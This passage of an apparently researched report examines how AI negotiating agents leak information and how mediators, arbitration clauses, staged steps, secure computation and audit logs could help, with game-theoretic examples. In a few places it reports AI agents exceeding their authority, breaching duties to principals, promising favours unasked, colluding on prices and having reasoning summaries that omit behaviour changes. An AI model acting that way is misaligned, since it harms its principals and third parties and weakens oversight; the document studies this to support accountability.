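In *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, Rani (2026) measured how much such patterns reveal. In one example, an agent buying health insurance offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. Without being told the agent's budget, the insurer can guess that it is about $3,000. Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations and trained three kinds of machine-learning model to estimate an agent's limit from its behaviour. In 82% to 83% of cases, the estimate differed from the actual limit by no more than 5% of the possible range.

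Rani then added random variation to the offers, with more of it in the early rounds. Accuracy fell to between 33% and 40%, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal also fell, from 97.0% to 90.4%. Always guessing the average limit would have been right about 10% of the time, so the randomised offers still revealed a lot about the limits.

The simulated agents were unusually easy to read, because without the added variation they followed a fixed formula that reached their limit in the last round. Real agents may reveal less. But Rani's observers only watched, whereas an opponent could make offers designed to test an agent's limit, or combine what it learned from several negotiations.

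### Hiding every rejected proposal

A system can avoid this leak by never showing the parties the rejected offers. Sakuma, Okuhara and Kawachi (2025), in *Scalability Evaluation of Secure Computations for Multi-Issue Negotiation*, built such a system for several agents choosing a package of items under a shared limit, such as a budget. Each agent keeps its valuation of each item private, and the software looks for the package with the highest total value.

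It keeps those values private by secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking pieces. Suppose one agent values an item at 7, another values it at 5, and all sums keep only their last two digits. The first agent splits 7 into 62 and 45, which add up to 107, or 07. The second splits 5 into 81 and 24, which add up to 105, or 05. One computer receives 62 and 81 and adds them to get 43. Another receives 45 and 24 and gets 69. Adding 43 and 69 gives 112, or 12, which is the correct total, although neither computer received the 7 or the 5.

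An earlier protocol by Fujita, Ito and Klein used secret sharing to hide the agents' values but showed everyone each package under consideration. The agents could infer something about each other's preferences by watching which packages replaced others. Sakuma and colleagues hid the whole search. Their software repeatedly adds or removes an item, compares the totals in secret and decides whether to keep the change. It reveals only the final package and its total value.

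This privacy takes a lot of computing. With 17 agents, a negotiation took about three hours (10,659 seconds) and moved about 2.3 terabytes of data, compared with 11 minutes (677 seconds) and 71 gigabytes for the less private version. Generating random numbers was the main bottleneck with many agents. With only two agents, the steps that Sakuma and colleagues timed took about a minute. They ran everything on one laptop, so these times exclude network delays. Sending 2.3 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about five hours.

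The design still needs intermediaries. Two computers hold the pieces of each agent's values, and if their operators collude, they can reconstruct all of those values. The parties would therefore want operators with different interests, perhaps one chosen by each side. The secrecy also makes it harder for a principal to find out later what its agent gave up and why.

Announcing the total value of the final package creates another leak when there are only two agents. If the total is 100 and one agent values the package at 65, that agent knows the other values it at 35. With 17 agents, each can work out only the other 16 agents' combined value.

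### What the result gives away

Even perfect cryptography cannot hide what a party can work out from the result. Suppose software takes the seller's minimum of 60 and the buyer's maximum of 80, and announces only the midpoint, 70. The buyer knows its own limit, so it can calculate 2 × 70 − 80 = 60, the minimum the seller wanted to hide. The seller can find the buyer's 80 in the same way.

A yes-or-no test at a preset price reveals much less. The software asks each side whether it would accept a price of 70 and announces a deal only if both say yes.

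| Rule | Result | What the buyer learns | What the seller learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap check | Yes | The minimum is 80 or less | The maximum is 60 or more |
| Midpoint | Deal at 70 | The minimum is exactly 60 | The maximum is exactly 80 |
| Test at a preset 70 | Deal at 70 | The minimum is 70 or less | The maximum is 70 or more |

A preset price can miss good deals. If the seller would accept 40 and the buyer would pay 65, a test at 70 fails even though any price from 40 to 65 would suit them both.

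Gertner and Miller were not very worried about what a successful escrow reveals, because once a case has settled, the defendant cannot use its knowledge of the plaintiff's weak claim to pay less. This holds for a single lawsuit between strangers, but two companies whose agents trade every week could use what they learned in later deals. After a midpoint deal at 70, the buyer's agent could open the next negotiation at 60.

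Repeated tests can uncover even a well-hidden limit. If the seller's minimum is a whole number between 1 and 100, a buyer can find it with seven overlap checks by entering 50 first and halving the remaining range each time. Even if the result is binding, the buyer could start with a bid of 10 and raise it by 1 until it got a deal, at a price close to the seller's minimum. The software therefore has to limit the number of attempts and prevent a principal from getting more by creating new agents.

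Gertner and Miller recommended allowing only one attempt unless the parties learn something new, for example when they exchange evidence before a trial. They also pointed out that people who expect a second chance have less reason to make a reasonable offer the first time.

A party might also quit once it has seen the result. In the overlap check described above, the buyer decrypts the answer first and could claim that its connection failed instead of telling the seller. With a midpoint rule, the buyer could refuse to pay 70 after learning that the seller would take 60. The parties can discourage this by paying deposits that a quitter forfeits, or by committing to the result before anyone sees it. In Gertner and Miller's scheme, the plaintiff's offer would include a request to dismiss the case, which would take effect if the two offers crossed and the defendant paid.

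### Why parties still misstate their limits

Privacy protects a party that reports its true limit, but it doesn't give the party a reason to do so. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 80 under the midpoint rule, and the seller honestly reports a minimum that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If the buyer bids 80, it gets a deal 80% of the time at an average price of 60, so its average gain is

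0.8 × (80 − 60) = 16.

If the buyer bids 53, it gets a deal only 53% of the time, but at an average price of about 40, so its average gain rises to about 21. The seller has a similar reason to exaggerate its minimum.

The economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out in 1983 what happens when both sides bid strategically. In their double auction, the buyer and seller submit sealed bids and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's. Suppose the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are each equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. In the best-known equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, they bid

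buyer: (2/3)v + 1/12,  seller: (2/3)c + 1/4.

The buyer and seller trade only when the gain from trading, v − c, is at least 1/4. In the example of 60 and 80 (0.60 and 0.80 on this scale), the buyer would bid about 0.62 and the seller would ask for 0.65. They would fail to agree, although both would have been happy with 0.70.

Half of all such pairs could gain by trading, but only 28% of all pairs trade. Because the missed deals are the least valuable ones, the pairs still achieve 84% of the possible gains. A preset price of 0.5 would achieve 75%. Neither side could profit by lying about whether it would accept 0.5, and a deal would reveal only which side of 0.5 each limit was on. For parties that value privacy, the preset price may be worth the extra missed deals.

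Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the same year that no rule can ensure that a buyer and a seller trade whenever both could gain, if taking part is voluntary and nobody outside pays a subsidy. Their theorem covers cases where each party knows only their own value and neither can be sure that a trade would be worthwhile. It holds however the parties submit their bids, so encrypting them doesn't remove the limit. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the Chatterjee-Samuelson equilibrium does as well as any unsubsidised rule can.

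*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) uses this problem to test AI negotiators, which must find out by bargaining whether any price would suit both sides. Better negotiators might approach the theoretical limit but could not exceed it. Human principals may do worse. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* reports that people persistently shade their bids and sometimes choose a strategy when another would always do at least as well. Some people might therefore understate what they would pay even under a rule that gave them no reason to.

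### What observers still see

Secure computation can break a reputational deadlock if enough of the damage comes from making offers. In the earlier bargaining example, suppose each side's reputational loss is 8, and 3 of that comes from being seen to make offers that the other refuses. Hiding those offers reduces the combined loss from 16 to 10, which is below the limit of 12, so a deal is possible. If only 1 of the 8 comes from the offers, the combined loss falls only to 14 and the deadlock remains.

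Even when cryptography hides rejected offers, people can see whether the final agreement falls short of a public demand, if its terms are visible. A government that tells voters it will accept nothing below 90 and then signs at 70 has visibly given up 20. Gertner and Miller also thought escrows less likely to help when a defendant wants a reputation for toughness to deter future lawsuits, because other potential plaintiffs may draw conclusions from its settling at all. The software is therefore most useful before either side has announced what it will accept.

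## Could mediators, staged steps and vague terms be built into protocols for AI agents?

Secure computation can hide the offers that two sides reject, but not the concessions visible in their final agreement. Mediators, courts, staged steps and vague wording help with those concessions, and each could be implemented in software. Researchers have tried some of these remedies with AI agents, while others exist only as draft standards or theory.

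### A program that yields for both sides

The game theorists Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a mediator that acts for players who delegate to it, instead of suggesting terms. It is a program with a rule fixed in advance, and each player either makes its own move or lets the program make it. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a player can always refuse to delegate, but cannot delegate and then secretly do something else.

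The game of Chicken shows what such a program can achieve. Two AI agents, A and B, each choose whether to yield or stand firm. If both yield, each gets 3. If only one yields, it gets 1 and the other gets 5. If neither yields, both get 0. Mutual yielding is unstable because either agent could stand firm and get 5 instead of 3. The program yields for both agents if both delegate to it, but stands firm for an agent that delegates alone. The table gives A's payoff first.

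| | B yields | B stands firm | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yields | 3, 3 | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |
| A stands firm | 5, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A delegates | 5, 1 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both delegate, each gets 3. If A refused, the program would stand firm for B, and A would get at most 1. The same is true for B, so neither gains by refusing.

Observers also learn little about an agent's resolve from its choice to delegate, so they can't treat that choice as a sign of weakness. In the table, delegating is never worse than standing firm, and it is better when the other agent delegates too, so even an agent determined to stand firm would have a reason to delegate.

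The program's threat to stand firm must be binding. If A delegates and B stands firm, A gets 0, and A's principal would want to step in and yield for 1. If B expected that, it would stand firm and collect 5. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* considers mediators that can respond to the moves of players who did not delegate. In Chicken, a mediator that used this ability to rescue lone delegators would create the same problem, because it would reward agents for refusing to delegate. But a binding threat is dangerous if B stands firm because of a software fault, since the program will then start a fight nobody wanted.

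The program does not remove the old, unequal outcomes either. If A is sure that B will stand firm, A still does best by yielding.

### Trials with learning agents and language models

Ivanov and colleagues trained agents and a mediator together by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents almost never cooperated without a mediator. When they had one, they delegated to it about 96% of the time, and it learned to cooperate when both agents delegated.

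Disputes with more than two parties are harder to mediate. Suppose three agents can each put 1 into a pot, which is doubled and shared equally. If all contribute, each gains 1. If only two delegate to a mediator and it contributes for them, those two gain 1/3 each, while the third keeps its money and gains 4/3. The third agent therefore prefers to stay out. The mediator can solve this by contributing only 75% of the time when only two agents delegate, which cuts the outsider's average gain to 1 and removes its reason to stay out. With ten agents, a mediator that ignored this problem achieved almost none of the possible gain, while one trained to discourage free-riding achieved 83%.

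*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) was the first test of such mediators with language models. Six models played four games in which each player gains by exploiting the others. Before each game, every agent proposed a mediator, and the agents voted on which to use. Without a mechanism, the models achieved 7% of the possible gain from cooperation. Mediators raised this to 70%, and contracts that promised payments for particular moves raised it to 80%. GPT-5.2, which never chose a concession in Payne's nuclear games, did well with a mediator. The weakest models often failed to delegate to a mediator even when it was in their interest.

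The experiment shows that language models can use this kind of mediator, but it doesn't show that the mediator saves face, because none of the four games was Chicken and nobody measured what the agents concluded about each other's resolve. Tewolde and colleagues also warn that agents could use mediators to collude. For example, sellers' pricing agents could delegate to a program that keeps prices high for everyone.

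People have had less success with software mediators that collect private information and then recommend a settlement. In a laboratory version of the game that Hörner and colleagues had analysed, participants were more honest with a computer mediator than with each other, but they did not reach peaceful outcomes more often. Slight dishonesty was enough to upset the program's carefully balanced recommendations.

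Agents must also trust whoever runs the mediator. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that mediators may act strategically themselves, much as an auctioneer can exploit what bidders reveal. Publishing the mediator's code helps only if the agents can confirm that the mediator is running that code.

### Choosing a judge before there is a dispute

An arbitration clause is easier to turn into software. Two agents could include one in every contract, naming the arbitrator, the evidence each side must keep and a deposit that a party forfeits if it ignores the ruling. Proposing a standard clause doesn't make either agent look weak, and neither knows at signing which of them will need it.

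In the earlier court example, the losing side would comply only if defying the ruling cost it more than 1, so a deposit of 2 would be enough. Governments rarely make such deposits, but software agents that already pay through escrow could make them routinely.

Several drafts describe parts of this system. *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025) sets out how autonomous agents could file disputes and submit evidence, and defines the phases of a case from filing to award. A related draft, *ATXN* (2026), defines when an agent's obligation begins and lets the principal publish a signed notice of revocation. Without these provisions, a principal that dislikes a ruling might claim that its agent had no authority to agree to arbitration.

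Stone (2026), in *ADRP*, distinguishes cryptographic proof from satisfaction of a contract. If an agent buys a market report, a digital signature can prove that the seller delivered a particular file at noon, but someone still has to judge whether the report was any good.

All three are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the body that develops internet standards. None is an adopted standard, and Kotecha's expired in April 2026. They also deal with agents that have already made a transaction. Two agents competing for the same market that have signed nothing would still have to agree on a judge during their dispute.

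### Small steps with automatic checks

Two agents could also sign a schedule of small, reversible concessions. Suppose two companies have cut off each other's access to their data. Restoring full access would cost each company 100 and be worth 140 to the other. If they restored it all at once, either could save 100 by breaking its promise, so each would need to deposit more than 100.

Now suppose the schedule has ten equal steps. After each one, software checks whether both companies have restored the promised access, and stops the process if either has not. A company that cheats on a step saves only 10, so a deposit of 11 is enough to deter cheating. Without any deposit, each would have a reason to cheat on the last step, and if they both foresaw this, they might cheat on earlier steps too.

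Staged steps work only for promises that software can check. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments whose breach other players can detect by watching what happens. One kind is disarmament, a promise not to use certain actions. An agent could much more easily check whether a rival has reopened a data connection than whether it has dropped its plans to close it. The steps must also be fully reversible. A company can cut off access again, but it can't take back data that the other company has copied.

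An automatic schedule loses part of what made GRIT, Osgood's scheme of unilateral steps, persuasive, because a step that a contract requires is little evidence of goodwill. For the same reason, it is also little evidence of weakness. If the schedule stops at the first missed step, a network fault could start a new quarrel, as a single error can in tit for tat. To reduce this risk, the schedule could allow a short grace period and one missed step before it stops.

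Making every step reversible can also reduce what agents gain from cooperating. In a repeated version of the three-agent pot game, Ivanov and colleagues tested a mediator designed to discourage free-riding. The agents achieved 48% of the possible gain when they could withdraw from the mediator after every round, and 99% when they had to delegate for ten rounds at a time. A schedule may therefore work better if each step binds both sides for a while.

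Reversibility is most useful before a demand becomes binding. Two agents might each lock in a demand for 60% of the same prize before either learns of the other's demand. *Boomerang*, a proposal posted on an online forum, would delay when commitments become binding. At the end of the delay, each agent would confirm or withdraw its commitment, and could make that decision depend on the others' earlier decisions. Withdrawing might still look weak, but less so than abandoning a final demand.

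### Code has to pick one reading

Vague wording is the hardest device to build into software. Two governments can sign a treaty that promises "best efforts" and read the phrase differently. But a program that releases a payment for "timely" delivery needs a test it can apply, such as delivery within 48 hours. If the programmer leaves the test out, the program may fail or follow its default setting.

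Agents could instead sign a contract in two parts. Code would carry out the settled terms, while ordinary language would cover the points they postponed. For each open point, the contract would set a deadline, name who will interpret it and specify what happens in the meantime. Suppose two companies' agents agree to share revenue from a joint product but cannot agree on who contributed more. The code could pay each company 40% at once and hold the remaining 20% until an arbitrator decides.

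The temporary rule needs as much care as the final one. If one company held the disputed 20%, it would gain from every delay, as Israel did from holding the land after Resolution 242. Putting the money in escrow removes that advantage.

Like any openly postponed decision, this design protects reputations less than an ambiguous phrase does, because anyone who reads the contract can see which points are undecided.

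### Revealing a secret only to a committed partner

Software might also do things that diplomats cannot. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) considers agents that reveal private information only if the other side has already committed not to misuse it.

Their example is a war over territory, illustrated here with invented numbers. The territory is worth 100, and a war would cost each country 10. Country B would win with probability 0.8 if its army is strong and 0.4 if it is weak. Country A thinks there is only a 20% chance that B is strong, so it offers B 30, which is what a weak B would expect from a war. A strong B expects 70 from fighting, so it rejects the offer and goes to war, which leaves A with an expected 10.

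If B could prove its strength, A and B might agree to give B 75 and A 25, which is better for both than war. But A's inspectors would also discover a weak point in B's defences. If A then attacked that point, B would lose 20 and be left with 55, so B refuses the inspection and fights. With conditional disclosure, B's program would reveal B's strength only to a program committed to giving B 75 and not attacking.

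DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that agents with this ability can reach efficient agreements that private information would otherwise block, including in cases where Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that ordinary bargaining must sometimes fail. The agents can check that what others reveal is true, so they don't need a rule that gives them an incentive to be honest. The proof shows that such agreements are possible in equilibrium, but it doesn't show that agents will choose them.

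Building these agents raises several problems:

- Each program has to predict what the other will do, which depends on what the other predicts about it. To stop this going on forever, the programs occasionally cooperate without checking.
- Showing a rival the code may reveal the secrets inside it. One suggested solution is to put copies of both agents in a secure box, where they can inspect each other but report only what both have agreed to reveal. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.
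- An agent must prove that it really runs the code it has shown. *Conditional Recall* notes that someone could change the code after the inspection, and *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that revealing source code may be impractical.
- A neural network's commitments may be spread across its parameters in a form that another developer's agent cannot read.

DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and commitment abilities their theory required. If agents acquired those abilities, the theory could be useful in a reputational deadlock. A government can't prove how much it would suffer before yielding, but an AI agent's instructions and limits might be open to inspection. Even then, the agent's principal could later replace it with a tougher one.

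### Agreeing to a less harmful fight

A safe Pareto improvement changes how agents play out a conflict so that no side is worse off, whatever would have happened otherwise. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, illustrate it with two countries that want the same oil-rich desert. Each parliament leaves the decision to a representative, who can send an army to demand the desert or refrain. If both do, the countries fight a devastating war.

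The parliaments agree in advance to send only their leaders, and they instruct the representatives to treat two rival demands as if those demands still meant war. The table shows what the countries themselves receive.

| Representatives' choices | With armies | With leaders only |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
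| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The only change is that a clash becomes harmless, so the parliaments don't have to agree on who would have won, and neither has to give up its claim in order to sign. But each instruction must depend on the other, because a country that sent its army against an unarmed rival would get 5 and leave the rival with −5.

The representatives must also keep fearing the clash, even though it is harmless. If they treated it as worth 1, both would always demand the desert, and a country that had expected its rival to back down would refuse to sign because it would get 1 instead of 2. The same problem appears in the earlier condition for a deal, where less damaging fights leave less room for a settlement.

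Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, explain why agents may need this roundabout method instead of a fair compromise. In Chicken, each player may expect the other to yield, or claim to as a bargaining tactic. If both do, neither will accept an even chance of winning. In the paper's solution, the players choose symbolic moves, and a binding contract turns the result into real actions and payments.

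In one example, each player loses 9 in a clash, and a player that yields alone gets 1 while the other gets 5. The contract moves every payoff halfway towards 5, so each player loses only 2 in a clash and a player that yields alone gets 3. The extra value comes from an action that gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player would never choose this action without the contract, which lets the first compensate it for doing so. In randomly generated games, allowing such payments made safe improvements available much more often than earlier methods did.

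*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes another version, in which programs compute what they would normally do and, if the result would be wasteful, replace it with one that is better for both.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested one piece of this theory on language models in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They wanted an agent to respond to a harmless threat exactly as it would to a harmful one. For example, a rival might threaten to burn $100 of its own money instead of spending $100 on advertisements attacking the agent's principal. If the agent cares equally about both, the rival can make the harmless threat without losing any bargaining power.

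Researchers compared four methods on 101 scenarios. Telling the model to treat a harmless threat like the corresponding harmful one worked much less well than training it on examples or using three separate prompts. The three prompts detected a harmless threat, translated it into the harmful one, and asked the model to respond to the translation. The last prompt did not mention the harmless threat, so the model could not stand firm just because it knew that nothing bad would happen. The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

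The training experiments used GPT-3.5, which is much older than today's models, and the models could only give in or refuse. The agent must also convince the rival that it cares about the harmless threat, or the rival will go back to the harmful one. Even if all this works, a safe Pareto improvement does less for reputation than the other devices. It makes a clash less destructive, but others can still see an agent yield to avoid one.

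### What current standards support

The best-known standard for communication between AI agents is Agent2Agent, or A2A, which Google announced in April 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation. Version 1.0 appeared in March 2026, according to *A2A Protocol v1.0*, an online guide. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists goals such as discovering what other agents can do, managing shared tasks and exchanging information securely. In the specification, "negotiation" means choosing between formats such as text and files, not bargaining over terms.

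*Standardized Agent-to-Agent Commercial Negotiation and Settlement Protocol* (Yavary, 2026) comes closer to bargaining. A buyer's agent scores and ranks its options, then selects a provider, and a tamper-evident log fixes the terms. Such a log could record an arbitration clause or a schedule of steps, but the protocol is a published technical proposal, not an adopted standard.

| Device | What a protocol would have to add | Evidence so far |
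|---|---|---|
| Mediator that acts for both sides | Binding delegation to a published program | Tests with learning agents and language models |
| Arbitration clause | A named arbitrator, agreed evidence and a deposit | Internet-Drafts |
| Staged steps | A schedule, automatic checks and a deposit | Theory of checkable promises |
| Postponed terms | A deadline, an interpreter and a temporary rule | Dispute drafts cover part of the need |
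| Conditional disclosure | Proof of which code is running, and a secure place to inspect it | Theory only |
| Safe Pareto improvement | Linked instructions that both sides can verify | Theory, plus tests of responses to harmless threats |

Agents could send the messages for any of these devices over A2A and use separate software to make the commitments binding. Arbitration clauses and staged steps would be the easiest to add because they need only contracts, records and escrow accounts. Conditional disclosure would be much harder because it depends on some way of inspecting agents' internal workings, and A2A lets agents work together without that access.

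## Who should see what AI agents concede?

A company that lets an AI agent settle disputes needs to know what the agent agreed to and why. But many face-saving devices depend on secrecy. A secret concession has to stay hidden from other rivals, and in private bidding a party's limit has to stay hidden from its opponent. These devices would stop working if everyone could see everything, but nobody could tell a sensible compromise from a bad or dishonest one if it were all hidden.

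### One concession, many copies

Suppose two manufacturers, A and B, buy steel together and owe the mill a $100,000 penalty for ordering too little. Their purchasing agents disagree about who should pay. Arbitration would cost each company $30,000 and leave each paying half the penalty on average, so each expects to lose $80,000. Any split in which each pays less than $80,000 is better for both than arbitration.

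Now suppose each company also runs copies of its agent on 40 other contracts. If the partners on those contracts learned that the agent had conceded, they would bargain harder and win an extra $1,000 each on average, so settling openly would cost each company another $40,000. Neither would then pay more than $40,000 of the penalty, which would leave $20,000 unpaid, and the companies would go to arbitration.

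If 40 different people managed those contracts, a concession by one would reveal much less about the others. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how similarly copies of a model make forecasts. Forty agents running on one model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters, because they made the same mistakes. Bargaining is a different task, and agents with different instructions may concede differently. Still, the result suggests that observers would be right to treat one copy's concession as evidence about the others. Secrecy would therefore be more valuable to a company than it would be with human negotiators.

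Logs also make secrecy more valuable. The earlier example of delayed disclosure assumed that the damage from a concession halves every five years as people forget, but a rival's software can search a complete record at any time. But a company may replace its agent within months, and an old log is then less useful for predicting how the new one will behave.

That ease of replacement weakens reputation in general. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) points out that an operator can change an agent's model, instructions, memory or tools while keeping its name, or discard a damaged name and start again. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) shows in a formal model that reputation may fail to keep an agent honest when a new identity is cheap, and that a deposit the agent would lose for dishonesty can help. Reputation for resolve has a similar problem. After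 conceding, A could announce that it had given its agent tougher instructions, but a weak company would say the same. Partners would probably judge A by its record as a company, whatever it called its agents.

Some agents behave as if a bad reputation were harmful to them, although Hu and colleagues also argue that agents don't experience it that way. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) had models choose between packages of tasks that paid credits to themselves and to another model. When told that future counterparts would see their choices, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became more generous. Claude Fable 5.1 was already generous and barely changed. Generosity was the way to earn a good reputation in this game, but in a dispute where agents wanted to look tough, the same sensitivity to reputation could make them refuse to settle.

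Keeping an agent's past concessions secret is futile when a counterpart can find out how the agent behaves without seeing them. If A's agent runs on a commercial model, B can rent that model and simulate the dispute 100 times. If the model gives way in 30 runs, B can be fairly confident that the true rate of concession is between 21% and 39%. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that such tests could in theory reduce mistrust, but that nobody had yet studied them with real strategic agents. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites earlier theory in which simulating the other side produces cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but can otherwise do harm by making new threats possible.

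B's simulation would not include A's private instructions or the most A is willing to pay. A therefore gains more from keeping these secret than from hiding how the model generally behaves, since anyone can rent it.

### The case for openness

The simplest argument for openness is that a principal cannot judge its agent from the result alone. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) turned the legal duties of human agents, such as loyalty, confidentiality and staying within their authority, into tests for AI negotiators. The 17 open-weight models negotiated for a simulated principal over matters such as refunds, medical bills and sales. They had breached at least one duty in 48% of the agreements they reached, and a principal who saw only the signed deal would have missed these breaches. Liu ran the models with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so the best current agents may do better.

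Agents may also promise things that never appear in the final terms. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents representing two employees had to decide which employee would take an unwanted task. In 31 of 180 cases, an agent offered the other a favour, such as a review or just "I owe you one". The offers almost never changed the outcome, but an employee would want to know about a favour their agent had promised on their behalf.

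Outsiders also have reason to want openness, because two parties can settle at their expense. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* examined trade after World Trade Organization disputes from 1995 to 2011. When governments settled early and in private, the complaining country gained disproportionately more than other members. The difference disappeared when a ruling made the facts known. Disputes that reach a ruling may differ in other ways from those that settle early, but an experiment found a similar effect. In *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, Agranov and Tergiman found that people competing for a share used private messages to make backroom deals, and that outcomes became more equal when all messages had to be public.

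AI agents add to this concern because language models that set prices can keep them high in simulated markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) found that markets were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market only when every firm used a different model.

Developers and regulators need accurate records too. If they learn only that an agent got a good deal by standing firm, and not what it quietly gave up, they may train or approve agents that are too stubborn. Critics of the Cuban cover-up feared that it had similarly taught later presidents to overvalue standing firm.

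*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes three ways to give outsiders more information: identifiers that show which agents are involved, real-time monitoring, and logs of what agents do. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that software has an advantage over human agents here, because developers can design it to record its own activity automatically.

### The case for closed doors

Negotiators can perform worse when the people they represent watch them. Fingleton and Raith (2005), in *Career Concerns of Bargainers*, modelled a buyer and a seller who each hire an agent without knowing how skilled that agent is. Skilled agents can learn something about the other side's limit and know when a tough bid is safe. Unskilled agents make some tough bids to look skilled. They make more such bids when their principals can watch the bargaining than when their principals see only the result, so more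 deals fail. Principals may therefore prefer not to watch.

AI agents have no careers, but their developers want customers to think the agents are skilled, and training could reward a tough style that customers like to read. A company can reduce this problem by testing an agent on hundreds of simulated disputes before using it. Once the company knows how good the agent is, it learns little more from a single transcript, so the agent gains little from showing off.

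Negotiating in private also protects a principal's reservation point, the worst deal the principal would accept. In Liu's benchmark, models disclosed this limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. Liu measured the effect of this mistake by adding a sentence that stated the limit to the messages of a simple rule-based agent. The agent's average gain fell from 70% of what it could have achieved to zero, because the simulated opponent then offered exactly that limit and refused to improve the offer.

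A leaked limit may do less harm against real AI opponents today than Liu's figure suggests. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that language models accurately described what the other side wanted but did not reliably use that knowledge to get better terms. But if companies keep their logs, better agents could exploit the leak later.

An agent can also leak what it knows about third parties. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026), a design study of agents that deal with several businesses at once, explains that software can control the release of a fixed fact, such as a delivery date, but cannot fully control what a counter-offer reveals. An agent with a better offer elsewhere will ask for more, which can hint that the other offer exists.

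As in back-channel talks between governments, privacy also lets agents try out demands and drop them without outsiders noticing.

The two cases mostly concern different information, so they conflict less than they seem to. Fingleton and Raith's model is about letting others watch the bargaining, whereas the trade evidence is about disclosing the facts of a dispute. *Open-door or closed-door?* (2004) also treats openness as a choice with benefits and drawbacks, and tests its predictions on eighteenth-century parliaments and the European Council of Ministers. For A and B, however, even the final terms are damaging if their other partners see them immediately.

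### Showing different things to different people

A and B could agree on the following rules before any dispute begins.

| Who | What they see | When | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company | Everything its own agent did | At once | The agent bargains too hard because its principal is watching |
| The other company | The agreement, and proof that the agent had authority to sign it | On signing | Deception during the talks goes unnoticed |
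| An independent auditor | Both agents' sealed records | After a complaint, or in a random check | Leaks and abuse of power |
| The public | The terms | After three years | Others act on a false picture in the meantime |

With these rules, A can check whether its agent promised favours or exceeded its authority. B sees that A paid $55,000 of the penalty, but not that A would have paid $70,000. The agents would need private computation to hide even the rejected offers from B, because otherwise they can only promise not to pass the offers on.

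Delaying publication also makes a deal possible. Suppose that after three years, when both companies have new agents and new contracts, disclosure would cost each only $10,000 instead of $40,000. Each would then be willing to pay up to $70,000 of the $100,000 penalty, so together they could easily cover it.

The auditor's record has to be complete and hard to alter. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) recommends recording, for each decision, the relevant facts, the options the agent considered, its reasons for choosing one, and the result. Each entry can carry a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so that an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint in the next. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that checking each action before the agent takes it and creating such a record adds less than ten milliseconds. Encrypting the record would seal it, and each company could deposit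 a key with the auditor.

Even a complete record may not explain why an agent conceded. Perrault and Wilder found that some changes in GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour hardly appeared in the summaries of its reasoning. The companies should therefore also keep the exact model version and instructions, so that the auditor can rerun the dispute with one fact changed. If A's agent concedes to B but refuses the same terms from another company, the auditor has evidence that the other side's identity affected the decision, which the written reasons might not show.

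The auditor cannot rely on complaints. Suppose the agents settle the penalty by also promising not to bid against each other for scarce steel. If that promise is worth $50,000 to each company, neither would complain. If the auditor opens one settlement in twenty and always spots such a promise, the fine has to exceed $1 million per company to make the promise unprofitable. A cheaper safeguard would be to show the steel mill any term that affects it. In the trade disputes, letting third parties take part significantly reduced the unequal gains, though critics say their participation makes settlement less likely.

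An auditor who can open every company's records would hold a great deal of commercially valuable information. Splitting that power can make oversight harder, as *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) shows in its study of China's national system for identifying agents. Two agencies each hold half of the link between an agent and a person, and each logs only its own part. This protects privacy, but no oversight body can combine the logs to check the whole process. A and B could instead require two auditors to agree before opening a record, then let both see all of it.

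### What law and standards require so far

No rule in force sets out tiers like these for commercial agents. The European Union's AI Act comes closest on logging. It requires automatic event logs for high-risk systems and reports of serious incidents, such as deaths or breaches of fundamental rights. An agent that negotiates steel contracts is probably not high-risk under the Act, though some systems that help decide arbitration cases may be. A bad bargain would not normally count as a serious incident.

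The high-risk rules have also been delayed. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the rules were due to apply. The trade association Leaseurope says they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

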